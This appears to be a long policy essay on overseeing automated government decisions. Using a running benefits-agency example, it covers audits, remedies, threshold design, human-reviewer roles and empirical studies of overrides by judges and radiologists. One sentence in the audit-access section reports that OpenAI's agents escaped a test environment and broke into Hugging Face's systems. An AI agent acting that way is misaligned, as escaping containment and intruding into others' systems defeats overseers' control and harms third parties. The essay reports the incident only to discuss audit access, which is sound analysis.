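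A national audit office can examine how an agency checks its own decisions. In *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the veterans' department did not systematically measure how often its offices decided similar claims differently. In March 2026, twelve national audit offices published a joint audit of how prepared their governments were for AI, according to SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli office that coordinated it. Broad audits don't necessarily examine individual systems, so they can miss a benefits system that makes many mistakes in a government with a good AI strategy.

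Outside researchers often struggle to get access to the systems they want to audit. When Spain's interior ministry declined requests to audit a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, the Eticas Foundation audited it from outside with the help of victims, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). In Idaho, an algorithm that set disabled people's care budgets became public only through a class action, and the court then struck it down. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that researchers and civil society groups are vital to overseeing AI in Europe, and that the AI Act gives them too small a role.

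Access can also come with conditions that weaken an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

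Auditors don't always need to see inside a model. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, varying how much of each model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. More data and computing power helped more than seeing inside when the auditor was estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. But seeing inside was decisive when developers sometimes substituted the model's answer to a different query. These were small models trained on artificial data, so the results may not carry over to a benefits system. Still, they suggest that an auditor should ask for the decision records before the code, provided the records can be verified.

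Mashaw imagined a different kind of auditor, a "super-bureau" for all benefit programmes. It would be independent of each programme's politics, hear complaints about how agencies worked rather than about individual refusals, and give "binding advice". He called the idea rudimentary, but the bureau would combine an internal auditor's expertise with some of a regulator's power.

A bad audit can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. Green argues that human review gives much the same false assurance. Caputo wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards. That would give agencies a good reason to audit them, but if the standards are weak, it would also protect bad systems from challenge.

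### What must follow a bad finding

An audit protects claimants only if someone acts on its findings. The sample of 1,825 claims contains about 91 errors, so if the agency corrects only those, about 4,900 of the year's errors remain.

The first step is to stop the fault, which may not require stopping the whole system. If the benefits agency handed every claim back to its caseworkers, total errors would rise from 5,000 to 8,000 a year. Handing back only self-employed people's claims would be better. The system wrongly refuses 1,400 of the 7,000 self-employed people who qualify, while caseworkers would wrongly refuse about 210 if they were as accurate with this group as with other claimants. It would help to set the error rate for suspension in law before managers have a result to explain away.

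The agency must then reopen past cases. For the overdue-wages fault, it could search its refusals for people with one unusually high month of income, check each case and pay what it owes without asking anyone to apply. If the search found 1,500 possible cases, checking them at an hour each would take less time than the original audit. The American model of quality assurance doesn't guarantee that past cases will be reopened. ACUS says quality assurance systems are not mainly for correcting individual cases, and it only asks agencies to consider notifying officials who could remedy past decisions.

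Reopening old cases can also hurt people, because the same search might find claimants whom the agency paid by mistake and who spent the money in good faith. A law could let the agency reopen cases only in the claimant's favour. Taxpayers would lose some money, but claimants would have less reason to fear an audit.

Finally, the agency's leaders need a reason to act. If the agency only pays compensation, the money comes from the public, and the official who accepted a faulty update may lose nothing. But making leaders personally liable for every error an audit finds would give them a strong reason to avoid audits. It seems better to hold them liable for adopting a system without the required tests or for leaving a known fault in place. A director would then be liable for ignoring a report of the overdue-wages fault for a year, but not if they stopped the fault within a month.

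### The harm has already happened

The main objection to audits is that they come too late. AlWuhaib, writing in a journal for Asian national audit offices, says that auditors traditionally publish a report and the agency then has a year or two to respond. If the overdue-wages fault began just after an annual audit and the agency took a year to respond to the next one, about 1,000 people would be wrongly refused before the fault stopped.

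Spreading the same sample over the year would help. The agency would examine about 35 claims a week and, on average, find the third case of the fault after about 17 weeks, when the system would have wrongly refused about 160 people. The examiners would have to record the cause of each error, because three extra errors would hardly stand out among the 30 or so that a 5% error rate produces over that time.

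An agency could also check its sample before the decisions take effect. In 1980, the office that heard Social Security disability appeals checked decisions only after payments had begun, when it was too late to correct wrongful awards. Mashaw questioned this practice with a hypothetical example in which the office decides 100,000 cases a year and benefits last 60 months on average. If checking before payment prevents errors in a further 1% of cases, it avoids 60,000 months of wrong decisions. Holding back 5% of cases for three months to check them causes at most 15,000 months of delay.

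His example is too favorable to apply to the benefits agency. A 5% sample there would contain 5,000 claims and only about 250 errors. If benefits also lasted 60 months, correcting every error would save 15,000 months, exactly the number lost to the delay. The policy would be worthwhile if the agency checked claims within a week instead of three months, or if feedback improved decisions outside the sample, but that improvement can't be taken for granted. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for review (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*). *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* reports that even the selected cases fared no better than the rest.

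Reopening cases partly answers the objection, because people eventually get the money they were owed. But it doesn't give a home back to someone who lost it while waiting, and it corrects only errors that the agency can search for. An agency could fix many common faults without finding a mistake like the one that kept Catherine Taylor from getting housing assistance, so she would still have needed someone to look at her file.

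## Oversight at the design stage

Many of the faults that an audit finds were designed into the system before it decided any claims. Design-stage oversight means applying human judgment to a system's goals, thresholds and scope instead of to its individual results. Its supporters argue that these choices determine more of each decision than a later reviewer can.

### What the designers decide

Designers first choose what the system should predict. The benefits system could predict whether a claimant meets the legal test, whether a caseworker would have paid her, or whether the agency will later want its money back. A system that predicts caseworkers' decisions will copy their mistakes, and one that predicts repayments may turn away people whose income changes often. The caseworker who reviews the system's result sees only "refuse", and may not know which of these it predicts.

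Designers also choose the data. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews an article by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva on the algorithms American health insurers use to decide what to cover. Insurers train these algorithms on data "optimized for cost containment". A doctor who checks one refusal may overturn it, but she can't change the algorithm's objective.

Some of the most important design choices don't involve prediction. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to find unemployment fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, and that 44% were wrong where a human reviewer was involved. The reviewers probably helped, although the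 two sets of cases may have differed. But whoever decided that the system could penalize people for not replying had much more influence than any reviewer.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose the benefits system estimates each claimant's chance of qualifying and pays everyone whose chance is at least 50%. This rule produces the 2,800 wrongful refusals and 2,200 wrongful payments in the running example.

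Suppose 2,500 claims score between 30% and 50%, and 1,000 of these claimants qualify. If the agency lowers the threshold to 30%, it pays all 2,500, making 1,000 fewer wrongful refusals and 1,500 more wrongful payments. Another 2,000 claims score between 50% and 70%, and 1,200 of those claimants qualify. If the agency raises the threshold to 70%, it refuses all 2,000.

| Pay if the chance of qualifying is at least | Qualifying people refused | Non-qualifying people paid | Total errors |
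|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 3,700 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 2,800 | 2,200 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 4,000 | 1,400 | 5,400 |

The system is right 94.5% of the time at 30% and 94.6% of the time at 70%. An agency that published only its accuracy could switch from 30% to 70%, refuse more than twice as many qualifying people, and report a slight improvement.

Each threshold implies a view about which error is worse, even if the agency has never stated one. If a wrongful refusal is *h* times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the system's estimates are calibrated, the agency does least harm by paying everyone whose chance of qualifying is at least 1 ÷ (1 + *h*). A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is six times as bad should pay anyone with a chance above about 14%. A threshold of 70% treats a wrongful payment as more than twice as bad as a wrongful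 refusal.

The threshold can also change whether the system looks better than the caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 2,100 people and wrongly pay 5,900 when they work alone. At 50%, the system wrongly refuses more people than the caseworkers do, but at 30% it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

A reviewer can do little about the effects of the threshold. Each of the ten caseworkers sees about 10,000 claims a year, including claims from roughly 100 of the 1,000 people who would have been paid under a 30% threshold. She may help some of them if she notices something in the file, but the official who sets the threshold can help all 1,000 by setting it at 30%.

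### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide, but they think lawmakers who want a person involved usually go about it badly. Lawmakers assume that people are good at some things and machines at others, so a system with both must have the strengths of each. Engineers call this way of dividing work MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It goes back to a 1951 list for air traffic control, which gave routine tasks to machines and improvisation to people.

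The list is partly right, but a person and a machine affect each other when they work together. The combination can have the weaknesses of both. The person can slow the machine down, and her biases can make it less consistent.

In 2017, the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain rightly distrusted the ship's new navigation system, which was prone to errors, so he often used it in a manual mode. His distrust helped cause the accident, because he didn't know that this mode turned off safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station was in control, but the print was so small that neither helmsman noticed it.

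### Nine jobs for one person

Lawmakers also rarely say what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles, which can overlap. The examples here apply them to the benefits agency:

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Notice that the system counted a month's wages twice |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Decide claims by hand during a breakdown |
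| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain a refusal |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Meet the claimant and listen to her |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the result | Sign the refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | Let the agency say that a person is involved |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Limit how many repayment demands go out each day |
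| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | Remain employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Enter a claimant's details and explain the result |

These roles need different designs. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains refusals needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't necessarily need the power to change them. The ten-minute review in the running example does nothing for the claimant's dignity if the claimant never meets or hears from the caseworker.

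Crootof and colleagues want each rule that requires human review to state its purpose. An agency could then test whether the review achieves that purpose, by counting corrected errors or asking claimants whether anyone listened to them. Stating the purpose may also show that another measure would serve it better. If a union defends a job by saying that the worker catches errors, the obvious reply is to improve the software, which would not help the worker.

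Lawmakers who would rather not choose the human's purpose in the loop could require designers to state it, with lighter scrutiny if the answer is well defended and penalties if it is false. This seems harder to enforce, because no agency will write that it wants someone to blame, and Crootof and colleagues expect designers to be reluctant to admit it.

### Trains, reactors and medical devices

Some regulators already design rules around what people can do. Under American rules for automatic train control, designers must build systems that keep the operator actively involved, warn her before she has to act, and explain what they have done. The rules even limit a display to seven colours and require urgent information to be in the centre. Companies must also record their assumptions about how operators will perform, so that someone can later check them against experience.

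After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator began requiring certain applicants to show that their control rooms reflected current research on human performance. Its guidelines on the subject run to 563 pages. The FDA is less specific, because people use medical devices in so many places, but it requires makers of certain devices to show that the intended users can operate them effectively.

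Crootof and colleagues draw lessons about technology, people and organisations. The display must show the person overseeing the system what she needs to know, and the system must respond when she intervenes. She needs training for the situations in which the system fails, and her employer must not punish her for doing the job. They mention doctors who consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind the algorithm insists that the doctor makes the decision, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

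To apply these lessons, the benefits agency would show the caseworker the original payslip as well as the system's summary, train her on past errors, and drop any target that rewards her for agreeing quickly. It would also write down that it expects her to catch, say, half of the wrong refusals, and check whether she does.

These three examples are limited as models because they come from fields where failures can kill people and a specialist regulator can justify the expense of heavy rules. Crootof and colleagues accept that such rules may not be worthwhile elsewhere. People also disagree about what makes a benefits decision fair, whereas the goal of fewer train crashes is uncontroversial.

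They use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid, because it divided duties between the developer and the user and left nobody responsible for the person and machine together. The final Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight, which answers part of the complaint, but it keeps the division of duties.

### Automating only the good news

A designer can also limit human review to the decisions where it matters most, for example by letting the system grant requests but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does this with some applications. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes IRCC's tool for processing visitors' requests to extend their stay. The tool approves the eligibility of routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of them. An officer still does the security checks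 and makes the final decision on every request, although IRCC fully automates approvals for some other types of application.

IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says that none of the department's tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

Several American states now require something similar of health insurers. Washington's 2026 law on refusals took effect in June, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Iowa lets AI do the first review but requires a qualified person to make any refusal, the National Law Review reports. The Texas ban appears stricter. The AMA, which represents American doctors, notes that it covers refusals an automated system makes even "partly". An insurer may therefore struggle to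 justify giving its reviewer an automated recommendation to refuse.

The EU has written the same idea into law for ETIAS, a travel permit for visitors who don't need a visa. If a search of databases and risk indicators finds nothing, the system will normally issue the permit within minutes. Otherwise, officials will handle the application, normally within 96 hours, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) forbids them to decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator. Nobody has used the system yet, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, reported in October that a launch this year was unlikely.

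In the benefits agency, the system would pay 69,400 people immediately and leave 30,600 claims to the caseworkers. The 2,200 wrongful payments would remain, and they may benefit the recipients only briefly if the agency later demands the money back. A favourable decision for one person can also hurt another, as when two people want the same flat. Finland's rules address this by letting an agency automate a decision that nobody can appeal only if the decision grants a request and doesn't concern another party.

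Caseworkers may also work out what the system decided. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a post on the lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration, suggests that an officer who knows how the software has sorted an application might be swayed by it. In the benefits agency, 91% of the claims left for caseworkers should be refused, so a caseworker in a hurry has good reason to guess "refuse". The agency could mix in some claims that the system would have paid, without telling caseworkers which ones. That would make the guess less reliable and let caseworkers check some of the system's decisions to pay.

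The most serious objection is that people who don't get an automatic approval may wait a long time. About 122 claims a day would go to caseworkers, and the agency could handle them with three caseworkers instead of ten. If it cut its staff to three, a surge like the one described earlier would leave a backlog that took almost eight years to clear. The agency's figures could still look excellent, because 69% of claimants would get an immediate answer and the median wait would be zero.

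The system would no longer refuse qualifying self-employed people automatically, but they would also wait much more often than everyone else who qualifies, because it fails to approve so many of them. The agency should at least publish separate waiting times for people whom the system did not approve, and a legal deadline would make it harder to cut staff too far. Software doesn't guarantee speed either. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described a trial of AI in approving treatments as "horrendous".

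### Referring the uncertain cases

The system could instead approve or deny claims when its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Suppose the 10,000 claims with the lowest confidence contain 2,500 of its 5,000 errors. One in four of its answers on these claims is then wrong, compared with about one in 36 for the other 90,000.

The table uses the earlier assumptions about reviewers. Both kinds of caseworker correct half of the wrong results they see, but careful ones overturn 1% of the right results and overeager ones overturn 3%:

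| Design | Staff hours | Errors left by careful caseworkers | Errors left by overeager caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Review of every claim | 16,700 | 3,450 | 5,350 |
| Review of the least certain 10% | 1,700 | 3,825 | 3,975 |

If careful caseworkers review only the uncertain claims, the agency gets about three-quarters of the benefit of reviewing every claim in a tenth of the time. If caseworkers are overeager, reviewing every claim makes matters worse, but reviewing only the uncertain ones still helps because there are fewer correct results for them to overturn. If the agency kept all its staff, they could spend an hour and forty minutes on each uncertain claim instead of ten minutes.

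These results depend on people being able to correctly decide the claims that the system is uncertain about. Some claims are uncertain because the evidence is poor, and a caseworker with the same file may do no better. If she corrected only a tenth of the errors and overturned 3% of the correct results, the review would achieve almost nothing.

Reviewers may prefer focusing on borderline cases to checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, and wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities. The study was small and examined the reviewers' experience, so it doesn't show whether they would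 catch more errors this way.

The larger problem is that a system can be wrong with high confidence. The other 2,500 errors are among claims that no caseworker sees. In the overdue wages example, the system finds an income far above the limit and refuses the claim with high confidence. None of the 500 people affected by that fault would reach a caseworker unless they appealed, while routine review would have given each of them some chance of having the error caught. A false criminal record like Catherine Taylor's would have the same effect, because the system calculates its confidence on the assumption that the data are true.

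An agency can partly deal with this by referring claims for other reasons as well. Finland's KEHA Centre automates official statements used in deciding unemployment benefit. According to its October 2024 deployment decision, it can send a case to an official if the jobseeker's declaration conflicts with other records. An official also reads any statement a jobseeker submits after being invited to comment. The benefits agency could similarly refer anyone whose income jumps for a single month, and send caseworkers a random sample of the claims the system rates as certain.

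### Who chooses, and who signs

A data scientist can calculate how many errors each threshold produces, but has no special authority to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. That is a policy decision that an official answerable to the public should make, and if nobody makes it, the vendor's default setting becomes the agency's policy.

At IRCC, lawyers check the rules against Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy specialists check them against government standards, migration officers consider whether they fit the programme, and data analysts test whether they group applications sensibly. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, and it doesn't list applicants among the reviewers.

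Crootof and colleagues recommend consulting affected people early in the design. At the benefits agency, a few self-employed claimants could have explained that their income is irregular, before the system wrongly refused 1,400 claimants like them. Caseworkers could have raised the problem of overdue wages. Both groups could comment on the threshold without seeing the fraud rules, and the agency could publish how many errors the system makes at each setting without revealing how to cheat.

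The agency should then record what it chose, which alternatives it rejected and who approved the choice. The KEHA Centre's decision comes close to this, since it names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it, and records that the centre has appointed people responsible for quality and errors. For at least five years after a case closes, the centre must be able to show which rules decided it and where an official took part. The centre uses only fixed rules, not machine learning. An agency with a predictive system would also need someone to sign off on its threshold.

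This matters because responsibility otherwise tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the result, as with Elish's moral crumple zones. The Navy charged the captain of the *John McCain* with homicide, while Crootof and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who developed or deployed the navigation system. Some laws reinforce this pattern, such as Arizona's requirement that an insurer's medical director sign any refusal to approve a treatment as medically necessary, as summarized by the Arizona House of Representatives. That signature is useful to a patient, but if the software wrongly flags thousands of treatments, the official who approved its settings should also be held accountable.

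A signature achieves little unless someone can question the person who signed. Nobody can appeal against the KEHA Centre's decision to automate. A jobseeker can challenge only what happens in her own case, so auditors, parliament or the press would have to question the design itself.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Designers can't anticipate every case, such as the flood grant that the benefits system counted as income, but they could have set the system to refer any new type of payment for human review. This works if the records list the grant under a new name. If the bank data show only a deposit, the system will treat it as income and refuse the claim, and the agency will find out only when a claimant complains or a caseworker happens to read the file. So good design reduces the need for individual review, but people still need a way to reach someone who can correct the result.

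Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date. If a large employer closes, many more people with unusual final payslips will qualify, and a claim the system scores at 45% may have a 60% chance of being valid. At the same threshold, the system would keep refusing these people. An official's approval should expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the mix of claims changes sharply, so that someone has to review the numbers again and sign for them.

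## Does a human reviewer make decisions more accurate and consistent?

The benefits system will make some mistakes however well its designers choose the thresholds. The usual argument for routine review is that caseworkers will catch them. Whether review does more good than harm depends on how many wrong results caseworkers correct and how many right ones they overturn.

### When review reduces errors

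Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *s* of the wrong results and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces errors only if

*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If *e* is 5%, *s* is 40% and *f* is 3%, the reviewer corrects 2% of all decisions and wrongly changes 2.85%. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%, or 850 more errors a year at the benefits agency.

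The test gets harder as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to find and more right results to spoil. If a reviewer always corrects 40% of wrong results, this is how careful she has to be with the right ones:

| System's error rate | Share of right results she can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

A caseworker who corrects 40% of the system's errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct results improves accuracy when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but reduces it once the system's error rate falls below about 7%, even if her skill stays the same. She may also find it harder to keep correcting 40% of errors, since a better system probably makes fewer obvious ones.

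The answer can change if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the caseworkers review only the 30,600 refusals, of which 2,800 are wrongful. They correct 40% of the wrongful refusals but also overturn 6% of the right ones. Wrongful refusals fall by 1,120 and wrongful payments rise by about 1,670, so the agency makes more errors overall. But anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should still want this review. Each side of the inequality therefore has to be multiplied by the harm done by each error of that kind.

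An agency can apply this test without knowing its system's error rate. The left side of the inequality is the share of decisions the reviewer rightly overrides, and the right side is the share she wrongly overrides. The agency only needs to check the overrides, because when she agrees with the system, the result is the same as it would have been without her.

### People and AI in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments on people working with generative AI, read the papers and pool the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers.

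People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.53. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average performance, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

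That result is encouraging for an agency whose caseworkers now decide everything themselves. An agency that could let its system decide alone needs a comparison that includes the AI working alone, and only 171 of the measured effects came from experiments that tested this. In those experiments, the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.35. An average score for the combination would beat only about 36% of the scores of the better one alone.

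This is an average over very different experiments, some of which measured speed or creative quality instead of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The average also doesn't show whether the human or the AI was better. If the human was better, the combination's disappointing performance is no reason to remove the human.

An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. Wilson and colleagues cite it in their paper on humanwashing. Overall, combinations again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Where the human was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination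 did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what a mandate requires.

One research group's experiments show both patterns. People had to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time at either task:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
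|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, review works worst where agencies have the best reason to automate. When an agency buys a system because it is more accurate than the staff, its reviewers are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. When it buys a less accurate system to save money, its reviewers are closer to the people identifying birds, and the agency stands to gain much more from keeping them.

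The 2026 analysis found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea of referring only some claims to caseworkers, but it is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways.

### Why the mistakes have to differ

A reviewer can improve on a system only if she is right about some of the cases it gets wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a mathematical limit on this improvement. In its model, the human and the AI each give an answer and a confidence level, and a rule combines these into a final decision. If the two make mistakes on the same cases too often, no such rule can do better than the more accurate of them alone. They then disagree mostly on cases where both are close to guessing, so their confidence is a poor guide to who is right. If their mistakes overlap less,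 a rule that gives more weight to the more confident answer can do better than either.

The benefits agency illustrates the extremes. Caseworkers alone get 8,000 claims wrong, and the system gets 5,000 wrong. Suppose the caseworkers would also make every one of the system's mistakes. They and the system then disagree on 3,000 claims, and the system is right on all of them, so every override does harm. If the caseworkers' errors are instead independent of the system's, the caseworkers are right on 4,600 of the claims on which the two disagree. They could then correct most of the system's errors, provided that they can tell which claims those are.

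In routine review, the caseworker usually reads the same file the system used, so a missing payslip will distort both their answers. The limit doesn't apply if she phones the employer, because she then has information that neither answer was based on. Guo and colleagues also exclude discussions in which people and machines reach new answers together. Their model predicted team accuracy well in image-labelling experiments, but nobody has tested it on welfare claims.

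### Judges and parole officers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the best-known field study of overrides, examines bail decisions by judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges often overrode it.

It is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes, since a judge may just want to release more people than the algorithm recommends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the 70% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. This meant estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which they could do because the court assigned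 cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges released some of the kinds of people that strict judges detained, and the behaviour of those released suggests what the others would have done.

The judges' overrides increased misconduct among the people released by 2.4 percentage points. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

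The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the court couldn't have identified the better judges by counting overrides. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

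Taking the final say away from every judge would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have lost what the best tenth of judges added. A court with enough data could let only those judges override freely, although it might struggle to explain this to the others.

The randomised trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues seems to point the other way. It covered 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that a different risk score did not improve cash bail decisions. Showing the judge the score raised agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points. Following the score alone would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again if released without it.

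Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how one weighs the errors. The judge was clearly better than the score if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The two studies may be compatible. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested whether the algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did. The Wisconsin trial tested the score's recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. If that is what happened in Wisconsin, the county could change the threshold for recommending bail instead of relying on the judge to correct the recommendations case by case. The courts and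 scores also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

Parole officers in Georgia appear to have done better than most of the bail judges. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose risk scores were close to the line between two levels of supervision. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer people were arrested again within three years. When they chose lighter supervision, the number of people arrested again did not differ significantly, and officers saved some time. But stricter supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the study is weak evidence that officers picked the right people to supervise more strictly.

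### Radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from medicine, and particularly from scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compares AI alone, radiologists alone and the two together at three medical centres:

| | Clots missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 36 | 43 |
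| Radiologists alone | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Radiologists with AI | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The AI's errors were mostly false alarms and the radiologists' were mostly missed clots, so each could correct the other. The mathematics requires this kind of difference. The radiologists, like the people identifying birds, were also better than the AI when each worked alone.

A much larger study, described in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), reviewed 32,501 scans from 18 months of ordinary work at Northwell Health, an American hospital system. The radiologists, who had the AI's output, agreed with it 97.8% of the time. Specialists in chest imaging then examined every disagreement and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The figure was 85.6% when the radiologist had rejected an alert from the AI and 89.8% when the radiologist had reported a clot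 that the AI had not flagged.

The radiologists and the AI must have disagreed about 715 times. If the hospitals had followed the AI, they would have avoided about 81 errors and made about 634 others, so the radiologists' overrides corrected nearly eight errors for each one they introduced. The AI on its own was right at least as often as the benefits system in the running example, so a reviewer can pass the test even when the system is fairly good.

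AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports an earlier conference presentation on the same scans, in which the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements, compared with 11.3% in the published study. Even at 23%, the overrides corrected more than three errors for each one they introduced. The specialists who settled the disagreements were also radiologists, which may have slightly favoured the radiologists' readings. They didn't examine scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, so any clot that both missed wasn't counted. Radiologists with AI may therefore have found less than the published 99.2% of clots, but this doesn't affect the comparison with AI alone, which would have missed the same clots.

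Radiologists are not always more accurate than the AI. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 3,316 patients, the AI missed 23 of 717 confirmed clots, while the radiologists' original reports missed 60. The AI also raised 2 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 9. In this case, a hospital might have done well to use the AI to check radiologists' reports, rather than have radiologists check the AI.

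At the other extreme, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* evaluated one vendor's tool for finding and measuring small growths in the lung. In 52.3% of cases, the tool's output completely disagreed with radiology reports that independent radiologists had checked, and in another 31.7% it partly disagreed. With a system this unreliable, almost any competent reviewer would pass the test, but a hospital might reasonably question whether to use the tool at all.

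The radiologists at Northwell did much more than most mandates require of a reviewer. They had years of training in the task and read each scan themselves. A caseworker with ten minutes to approve a refusal doesn't have that training and usually doesn't have time to decide the claim independently. The radiology studies are good evidence for requiring a second full decision by an expert, but much weaker evidence about whether a quick check helps.

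### Michigan's fraud findings

Defenders of human review can also point to MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, whose record looks like a direct comparison of decisions with and without people. The 93% error rate for its fully automated findings comes from a state review of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported in January 2017. That May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave figures for findings in which staff had some involvement. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 such cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. (The Associated Press (2017) put this rate at about 44%, but the agency's own counts give the higher figure.)

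The findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often. But nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the two groups probably differed from the start. If 93 of every 100 accusations with staff involvement had also been wrong originally, staff would have had to throw out about 87 of those 93, and no correct ones, to bring the error rate down to 47.5%.

These reviewers probably handled cases in which the evidence of fraud was better to begin with, though they may also have removed some bad accusations. It is hard to believe that they were so good at reviewing, because they let the same basic fault through almost 5,000 times. In 72% of the reversed cases, the original decision had relied on averaging people's quarterly wages.

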